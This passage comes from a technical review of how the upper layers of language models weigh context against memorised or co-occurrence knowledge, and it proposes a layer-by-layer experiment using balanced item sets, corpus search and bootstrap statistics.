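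Sun and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's prediction just before and just after each MLP. They measured the difference between the two predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and treated this as the amount of stored knowledge the MLP had added. In the later layers, the score was clearly higher for the faulty responses than for the accurate ones. They conclude that late MLPs add too much stored knowledge.

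However, the score depends only on how much the prediction changes. Suppose the document supports "Paris", the model's training favours "Rome", and each has a probability of 0.5 before the MLP. The score is about 0.10 whether the MLP raises "Rome" or "Paris" to 0.9. Late neurons that adjust confidence or token frequency would also raise the score. Faulty responses may also contain more names and dates, and predicting these could involve larger late changes whether or not they are correct.

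An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Amplifying the late MLPs previously linked to faulty responses affected the loss on accurate responses more than amplifying other MLPs did, so these MLPs strongly influence the output. But Lad and colleagues found that MLPs tend to add longer vectors in later layers, so the larger effect may simply come from a larger disturbance.

Sun and colleagues also measured how closely each response matched the parts of the document that the attention heads attended to. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the match was closer for accurate responses. A detector that combined both measures separated faulty from accurate responses with an AUC of 0.75 on their main dataset, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier method they tested. The scores help detect errors, but they don't establish that the errors come from stored knowledge.

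### Amplifying what the late layers change

Two things a model learned in training can also conflict, even when the prompt is neither false nor ignored. A model asked for the capital of Washington State may have learned both that Olympia is the capital and that Seattle is the state's best-known city. *DoLa* (2023), by Chuang, Xie and colleagues, uses this example to illustrate a method that relies on late layers to favour the correct answer.

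The method compares the final layer's probability for each token with that of an earlier layer, and scores the token by

score(v) = ln p_final(v) − ln p_earlier(v)

Suppose an earlier layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.30. Seattle scores 0 and Olympia scores ln 6, or about 1.8, so the method picks Olympia even though the final layer still ranks Seattle first. The method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, to exclude those that are still very unlikely despite becoming more probable between the two layers. At each step, it chooses the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

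This effectively tests the late layers. If they only added the frequency shift a · ln f(v) to each logit, the score would equal that shift plus a constant. If a were positive, the method would then always choose the most common eligible token, and factual accuracy should fall.

It improved in most of the tests that Chuang and colleagues ran on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The first two columns below come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The third comes from a test in which the model must pick the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage.

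| Model | Best answer ranked first | True answers against false ones | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

The large gains are all in the second column, which scores answers by their probabilities. The method changes the spread of those probabilities, so part of the gain may not reflect better choices. The larger models hardly improved on the other two measures.

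For TruthfulQA, the best earlier layers to compare with were always in the upper half of the model, and in the top quarter for the 65B version. The method therefore amplifies changes within the upper layers, and on balance these changes seem to favour facts slightly. This doesn't contradict LASER, which improved some answers by deleting weak components of a single late matrix, because the late layers as a whole could still add useful information.

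### Why the tests disagree

One difference between the studies is which responses they compared. Sun and colleagues contrasted faulty responses with accurate ones, so they were looking for what goes wrong when the model follows its training over the document. Halawi and colleagues, like Ortu and colleagues, averaged over prompts on which the model often followed the context. The same model could show both patterns on different prompts.

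The studies also looked at different components. MLPs can use earlier parts of the prompt only through information that attention has moved to their position. Plausibly, then, attention usually supplies the answer from the context and MLPs supply one learned in training, as in the two-layer model that Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained. But this division isn't strict, because some attention heads favoured the true capitals and some suppressed "Google".

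The amount of computation the context requires may matter more than either. To continue "iPhone was developed by", the model only has to find the same words earlier in the prompt and copy what followed, and in GPT-2 small the false answer was already ahead less than halfway through the layers. To follow flipped labels, the model must classify the new review, recognise which examples belong to the same class, and then use their labels. It needs the review's ordinary sentiment to work out the flipped label, so the flipped label has to appear in a later layer.

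Halawi and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, the middle layers no longer predicted the true class better than chance. Those layers were using the ordinary meaning of the label words and had not yet learned the arbitrary labels from the prompt. A late switch to the context on such tasks could reflect the order in which the model has to process the information, rather than a tendency of the upper layers to favour the context. Gupta and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice options change places in the upper half of the model fits this too.

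Whether a model follows the context or its training probably also depends on the strength of the evidence on each side. GPT-J followed the flipped labels more as the number of worked examples grew. On the questions about capitals, models gave the true answer more often for countries that appeared more often in the training data.

Larger models rely more on training in one kind of test and more on the context in the other. Yu and colleagues found that larger models gave the true capital more often and followed the false sentence less, whereas Wen and colleagues found that larger models followed flipped labels more. A larger model may be better both at recalling facts and at inferring a rule from dozens of examples. In that case, "reliance on training" isn't a single quantity that rises or falls with size, and we have no reason to expect to find it in a single place in the model.

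### When the stored answer is correct

Even if late layers favoured stored answers in every test, this would not show that they fall back on surface statistics. On the prompt about Poland, the stored answer is Warsaw, so a model that gives it outputs a fact that contradicts the false sentence in the prompt.

The frequency results fit this reading better than one based on token counts. Yu and colleagues found that the more often a city appeared in the training data, the less often the model repeated it from a false sentence, perhaps because the model had learned more firmly which country that city belongs to. If common tokens had an advantage near the output, the model should instead repeat Beijing more often than Palikir, the little-known capital of Micronesia.

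Co-occurrence is harder to rule out. Models gave the true capital more often when it appeared with its country in many documents, but those documents also state the fact. Warsaw is both the correct answer and the city most closely associated with Poland, so a test with only Warsaw and London as candidates can't separate knowledge of the fact from word association. Flipped-label tests have the same weakness, because "charming" is a surface cue for praise and the review really is positive. Results on two film-review datasets had a correlation of only 0.43 across versions of OLMo3, which Wen and colleagues tentatively attribute to the longer reviews containing more obvious sentiment words.

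A third candidate answer would help distinguish recall of a fact from reliance on co-occurrence. Suppose the prompt states that the capital of Australia is Perth and then asks for the capital. Perth is the answer given in the context, Canberra is the correct answer, and Sydney is wrong but strongly associated with Australia. If the upper layers recall the fact, Canberra should become more likely relative to both Perth and Sydney. If they fall back on co-occurrence, Sydney should become more likely relative to both Perth and Canberra.

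## Designing a test that separates memorisation from generalisation by layer

Most experiments so far vary one factor at a time. Experiments with conflict prompts set a learned association against the context without checking whether the model has seen the same text before. Studies of recitation compare memorised text with other text, but they don't measure which continuation co-occurrence statistics favour. An experiment that varied both factors and measured every layer could separate the effect of memorisation from that of co-occurrence. Nobody seems to have run one in full, although the models, training data and search tools it needs are public.

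### Models with public training data

We can call a text unseen only if we can search the model's training data. To find out when the model learned a text, we also need checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Pythia and the OLMo family offer both. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides every checkpoint and the data for every stage of training, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It includes base models and versions trained further as chat assistants or step-by-step reasoners.

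In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made the comparison between seen and unseen text much cleaner. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on the same web text, but added extra texts, such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions, to the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from 0 to 256. Beforehand, they removed 7,540 documents that matched the extra texts to keep the copy counts accurate.

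The random draw matters because texts that are repeated often in an ordinary corpus may also be simpler. If a model does well on them, we can't tell whether repetition or simplicity is the reason.

| Models | Parameters | What they are best for |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Comparing sizes and checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Comparing base and post-trained versions |
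| Hubble | 1 and 8 billion | Comparing seen and unseen texts |

### What corpus search can establish

The search service infini-gram counts exact sequences of tokens in large corpora. Its *API Endpoint* lists indexes for the Pile, which is Pythia's training corpus, and for the full training data of several OLMo 2 models, but none for Olmo 3, so researchers would have to build that index themselves. *Infini-gram* (2024) reports that indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took less than three days on one 80-core machine and filled 10 tebibytes of disk. At that rate, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training stage would take up to 13 days and about 42 tebibytes. Ettinger and colleagues also released a sample of 150 billion tokens, which may be enough to estimate co-occurrence but can't show that a text is absent from the rest of the corpus.

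infini-gram can also count how often two phrases occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random subset of documents, and the estimate can wrongly come out as zero. The documentation gives "birds" and "oil" as an example. A zero for two common words is therefore a reason to repeat the search with a larger subset.

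A second service, infini-gram mini, counts strings of characters instead of tokens. According to its *API Endpoint*, it covers the Pile, a large filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and web crawls from January to July 2025. It can't count co-occurrences, but it is well suited to checking whether test items appear in training data, known as contamination.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used it to check 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculated

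η = (number of pieces found in the corpus) / (total number of pieces)

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. If a question has 20 pieces and the corpus contains 17 of them, η is 85%, so the question is dirty. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU were dirty, as were 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. None of the sampled items from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, were dirty.

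We should count an item as seen only if the corpus contains the question together with its answer. Of the dirty entries in the Pile, 72.5% appeared with the answer in the same form as in the benchmark, but 18.1% appeared without any answer. Another 3.1% were false alarms, usually because the question was very short. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched an unrelated dialogue in DCLM-baseline.

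A score indicating that a text is absent from the corpus is weaker evidence than one indicating that it is present, because the search finds only exact matches, including capitalisation, and can miss a copy with small changes.

Researchers can also search in the other direction, from a model's response to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds long verbatim matches in about 4.5 seconds per response, but they warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of the response. The tool can reveal a leak that other checks missed, but researchers shouldn't use it to decide which items count as memorised.

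### Test items in sets of four

The test items need to separate the effect of co-occurrence from everything else that could make an answer easier. If "surfer" occurs more often with "Sydney" and "senator" more often with "Canberra", for example, we can write four items with nearly the same words.

| Passage | Question | Right answer | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surfer grew up in Sydney and the senator in Canberra. | The surfer's home town is | Sydney | Favours it |
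| The surfer grew up in Sydney and the senator in Canberra. | The senator's home town is | Canberra | Favours it |
| The surfer grew up in Canberra and the senator in Sydney. | The surfer's home town is | Canberra | Opposes it |
| The surfer grew up in Canberra and the senator in Sydney. | The senator's home town is | Sydney | Opposes it |

Each city is the right answer once when co-occurrence favours it and once when co-occurrence opposes it. The right answer comes first in the passage once among the favoured items and once among the opposed items. This balances word frequency, length and position between the two groups.

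The corpus counts give the strength of the association. With n(surfer, Sydney) for the number of times the two words occur near each other,

association = ln( n(surfer, Sydney) · n(senator, Canberra) / ( n(surfer, Canberra) · n(senator, Sydney) ) )

Invented counts of 900, 400, 60 and 300, in the order of the formula, give ln 20, or about 3.0. The formula adds the PMI values of the two expected pairs and subtracts those of the other two, so the words' individual frequencies cancel out. If co-occurrence causes the difference between favoured and opposed items, the difference should be larger for sets with stronger associations. If it isn't, something else about the wording is probably responsible.

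A random draw then determines which sets go into the training data. All four versions of a set go in with their answers, or none do, because each version is nearly a copy of the others. Inserting all four also pairs each person with each city equally often, so it doesn't favour either city for either person.

The items must be hard enough that the model scores below 100% on unseen sets, or memorisation could not raise its accuracy. One way to make them harder is to add unrelated sentences between the passage and the question. The items must also be easy enough for the model to beat the 50% expected from guessing.

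The easier of two practical ways to do this uses Hubble, whose inserted texts include WinoGrande items. Each item has a blank and two possible answers, so researchers would only need to calculate which answer co-occurrence favours. The balance would be less exact than in purpose-built sets.

The other way is to train two copies of a Pythia or OLMo checkpoint further on the same ordinary text, inserting the sets of four for only one copy. This gives full control over the items but exaggerates memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter models memorised more when the inserted texts were all in the last quarter of training than when they were spread throughout. When the texts were only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Further training could therefore help to show where memorised text has its effect, but not how much text a model normally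 memorises.

In both designs, the model trained without the inserted texts is a check. It should do equally well on the sets the other model was trained on and the sets it wasn't. If it doesn't, either the draw made one group easier by chance or some of the items were already in the training data.

### Reading each layer in two ways

Each layer needs at least one lens and one probe, because a lens can miss an answer that isn't yet in the form of a next token, and a probe may learn to do the task itself.

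The sets of four remove one of the tuned lens's weaknesses, which is that it can show a constant shift in a word's logit too early. An item's margin is the logit of the right city minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose late layers add 1 to the logit of "Sydney" on every prompt because it is the more common word. In the order of the table of items, the margins change by +1, −1, −1 and +1. The average change is zero for both the favoured and the opposed items, so showing the shift too early doesn't change the co-occurrence effect.

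We can measure the frequency shift itself by comparing the average margin when "Sydney" is right with the average when "Canberra" is right. This comparison needs the logit lens, which shows a constant shift at the layer where it occurs. The shift cancels exactly for margins but only approximately for accuracy, so both are worth reporting.

The probe could predict whether the right answer is the first or the second city in the passage. Its training sets should use other people and cities, include as many opposed items as favoured ones, and contain nothing from the inserted texts. Otherwise the probe itself could learn the associations or the memorised items. The usual control task with random labels would show how much the probe can achieve by memorising.

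At the last layer, the logit lens must reproduce the model's own output exactly, and any difference means the code has a mistake. If the lens's accuracy drops near the output but the probe's does not, those layers still contain the answer, but it is no longer the top prediction for the next token.

### Calculating the two effects

Each layer now has four accuracies, one for each combination of favoured or opposed and seen or unseen. They give two numbers:

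co-occurrence effect = average of the favoured accuracies − average of the opposed accuracies

memorisation gap = average of the seen accuracies − average of the unseen accuracies

The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for three imaginary models. All three have the same middle layer but different final layers.

| | Middle layer | Final layer, model A | Final layer, model B | Final layer, model C |
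|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured, seen | 83 | 96 | 91 | 67 |
| Favoured, unseen | 81 | 80 | 89 | 65 |
| Opposed, seen | 74 | 90 | 50 | 58 |
| Opposed, unseen | 74 | 66 | 50 | 58 |
| Average | 78 | 83 | 70 | 62 |
| Co-occurrence effect | 8 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Memorisation gap | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

At model A's final layer, the co-occurrence effect is (96 + 80)/2 − (90 + 66)/2 = 10, and the memorisation gap is (96 + 90)/2 − (80 + 66)/2 = 20. Average accuracy rises from 78% at the middle layer to 83% at the final layer, but accuracy on unseen items falls from 77.5% to 73%, so the whole improvement comes from items in the training data. The gap is larger for opposed items (24 points) than for favoured ones (16 points), as we would expect if memorised text helps most where co-occurrence is misleading. Part of that difference could arise because accuracy on favoured items in the training data is already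 close to 100%.

Model B's final layer looks worse than its middle layer, although the model has memorised almost nothing. Its memorisation gap stays at 1 point, while the co-occurrence effect grows from 8 to 40. Someone who measured only average accuracy, or only the opposed items, could easily blame memorisation for the drop.

Model C's final layer looks worse still, but accuracy has fallen by the same 16 points in every cell, so neither effect has changed. This pattern doesn't support the claim that the layer returns to using co-occurrence or memorised text. The final layer may have dropped information it didn't need to predict the next token, or the measurement may have become less reliable there.

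### How certain the differences are

The four items in a set are not independent, so the whole set should count as one observation when estimating uncertainty. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws sets at random with replacement, recalculates both effects, and repeats this thousands of times. If there are 200 seen and 200 unseen sets, and accuracy per set has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the memorisation gap is √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points, and a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. Model A's gap of 20 points is well outside that margin of error, but a gap of 1 point could not be distinguished from zero.

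The claims about upper layers compare them with middle layers, so researchers should also compute the difference between the middle and final layers' scores in each bootstrap sample. They should choose the middle layer in advance or on separate items, because picking the layer that scores best on the test items would bias the comparison in its favour.

Testing many layers also produces false alarms. With 32 layers and a 5% threshold, we would expect 1.6 significant results even if no layer had any effect. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) deals with a similar problem when estimating memorisation in Pythia for many batches of text at many checkpoints. It bootstraps simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the estimates together. The same approach would work for layers.

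Resampling items doesn't capture differences between training runs. Nguyen trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data. N-gram rules tended to describe predictions well when the five models agreed, even for rare contexts. Predictions that varied between runs may be closer to noise. An effect at one layer of one model should therefore reappear in a second training run before we give it much weight.

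### Disabling parts of the upper layers

A growing memorisation gap shows that upper layers rank memorised answers higher, but the information could come from lower layers. To test whether upper layers store it, we could look for upper-layer neurons or attention heads that raise the margin on half of the seen sets, fix them at their average activation, and measure the gap on the other half.

Three comparisons are needed to interpret the result:

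- **Random components.** Disabling the same number of random components in the same layers shows how much of the effect is ordinary damage.
- **Other depths.** Repeating the selection and the test in middle and lower layers shows whether the upper layers are special.
- **Unseen sets and ordinary text.** Performance on these shows whether the components do general work.

Suppose disabling the selected upper-layer components in model A reduces the gap from 20 points to 4 and leaves accuracy on unseen sets at 73%. If disabling random components reduces the gap only to 18, and disabling selected lower-layer components only to 15, the result supports the claim that the upper layers store the text. If accuracy on unseen sets also falls to 60% when the selected upper-layer components are disabled, they probably help to produce any answer, memorised or not. If disabling the lower-layer components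 reduces the gap to 4 as well, recall depends on both upper and lower layers, and the experiment can't show which of them store the text.

Disabling the same number of components may do more damage in early layers than in late ones. To compare depths fairly, researchers could adjust the number disabled at each depth until the loss on ordinary text rises by the same amount.

Further training from a shared checkpoint also allows a more direct test of storage, which is to reset layers one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did. This would be much harder with Hubble, because each model in a pair had its own full training run, and swapping layers between them would probably break both.

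### Repeating the test

Checkpoints need to be close together early in training. In Pythia 1B, Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on memorised sequences with many copies diverged from the loss on comparison sequences after 256 training steps. For memorised sequences with few copies, this took about 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of training. After 10,000 steps, the model ranked the right token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised continuations.

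Published lists of memorised text aren't safe to rely on either. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences on the list they used, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Usually only a few tokens differed. This is another reason to use margins, since rounding differences change them only slightly but can turn an exact-match success into a failure.

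Size and depth need separate comparisons. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts from fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter models did. They also trained two models of about 1 billion parameters, one with 8 layers and one with 32. If memorised answers appear in the last third of both, relative depth matters. If they appear at about the same layer number in both, the upper layers of a shallow model may correspond to the lower layers of a deep one.

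Comparing the base Olmo 3 model with its post-trained versions would show whether further training moves either effect to different layers. The versions that reason step by step write text before answering, which gives them extra computation and changes the context for the answer. They should therefore also be tested on immediate answers to the same prompts as the base model. The post-training data should be searched separately, because it may contain items that were absent from the pretraining data.

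### What each pattern supports

| Change from the middle to the final layer | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Common or strongly associated answers gain on other answers | Statement 1 (predictions closer to corpus statistics) |
| Similarities between hidden states match the corpus's PMI values better | Statement 2 (geometry closer to co-occurrence) |
| Accuracy on unseen items falls with both lens and probe, at every token position | Statement 3 (less task information), for this task |
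| The memorisation gap grows, and disabling selected upper components shrinks it more than the controls do | Statement 4 (memorised text in the upper layers) |
| A probe does worse at the end of the passage but recovers at the end of the question | Specialisation for the next token |
| Margins shrink in every cell but accuracy doesn't, and undoing the change raises the loss on ordinary text | Calibration |
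| Only one reading method shows the change, or the gap also appears in the twin model that never saw the texts | A measuring artefact |

Several of these can be true of the same model. In model B, statement 1 holds because the predictions follow co-occurrence more closely, and statement 3 would also hold if a probe did worse. A shift toward frequent words can support both statement 1 and calibration if it lowers the loss on ordinary text. Testing statement 2 requires a separate RSA measurement, because the accuracies don't directly measure which hidden states lie close together.

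### Near copies of unseen items

An "unseen" item may have a close paraphrase in the training data, which makes memorisation look weaker than it is. Suppose model A correctly answers 93% of seen items and 73% of items that are truly unseen. If half the "unseen" items have near copies in the training data, and the model also gets 93% of those right, its accuracy on the unseen group would be 83%. The measured memorisation gap would then shrink from 20 points to 10.

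*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many such paraphrases of benchmark items in Olmo 3's training data, even though its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on paraphrased items raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on paraphrases of MBPP, a set of programming tasks, also raised scores on a different programming benchmark, so a model can learn something general from near copies.

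Near copies don't always help. Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions during pretraining, and the resulting models could not answer the original questions. Timing is one possible reason for the difference, since the paraphrases in the soft-contamination experiments came during fine-tuning.

Invented sets of four and random insertion avoid most of this problem. For existing benchmarks, *Soft Contamination* recommends a control benchmark from the same field and a small model that judges whether two items mean the same thing. Nguyen's overfitting check could also help because it needs no unseen text. As a model starts to memorise long passages, its loss on shortened versions rises, even for passages from the training data.

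### Facts that always appear in the same words

If every training document states a fact in the same sentence, a high score on that sentence could come from knowledge of the fact, a memorised string or the statistics of a long n-gram. All three predict the same next token, so no comparison of layers can separate them. The test therefore has to present the fact in a new form.

Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on them as sentences with a blank. The models did worse on these items than on unseen ones, and accuracy fell further as the number of inserted copies rose. Testing only in the original format could easily have made this memorisation look like real ability.

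The wording of the training data also affects how well models can use what they memorise. When biographies were repeated many times, an 8-billion-parameter model that had read different paraphrases recalled a person's details from the name alone better than one that had read exact copies. The test should therefore include some sets in several wordings and some in only one. If rewording removes the memorisation gap only for the single-wording sets, the items in those sets were memorised mainly as strings.

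### When the right answer is also the most associated one

For many facts, as with Warsaw and Poland, the right answer is also the most closely associated one. There is then no opposed version, and the co-occurrence effect cannot be calculated. Zhang and colleagues used two ratios for such facts:

comparison ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(London | "The capital city of France is")

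negation ratio = p(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / p(Paris | "The capital city of France is not")

Suppose a layer gives Paris a probability of 0.80 and London 0.01 after "is". The comparison ratio is 80, which fits either knowledge or association. If Paris still has a probability of 0.75 after "is not", the negation ratio is about 1.1, as simple association would predict. If Paris's probability instead falls to 0.05, the ratio is 16, so the layer distinguishes the statement from its negation. Researchers could use a lens to calculate both ratios at every layer.

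Common misconceptions are a problem for the negation ratio. "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" is a natural sentence, so a model that has learned the correct capital may give "Sydney" a higher probability after "is not" than after "is". Some correct answers may also follow "is not" in reports of mistakes or in trick questions. It would be safer to combine the ratio with questions that use the fact in another way, such as "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

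The sets of four avoid the problem by putting the answer in the passage, so they test whether a model uses its context instead of an association. A model could pass this test and still rely on co-occurrence when it has to recall a fact that isn't in the passage. Testing recall requires a separate version of the experiment, with invented countries and cities whose associations researchers can control during training.
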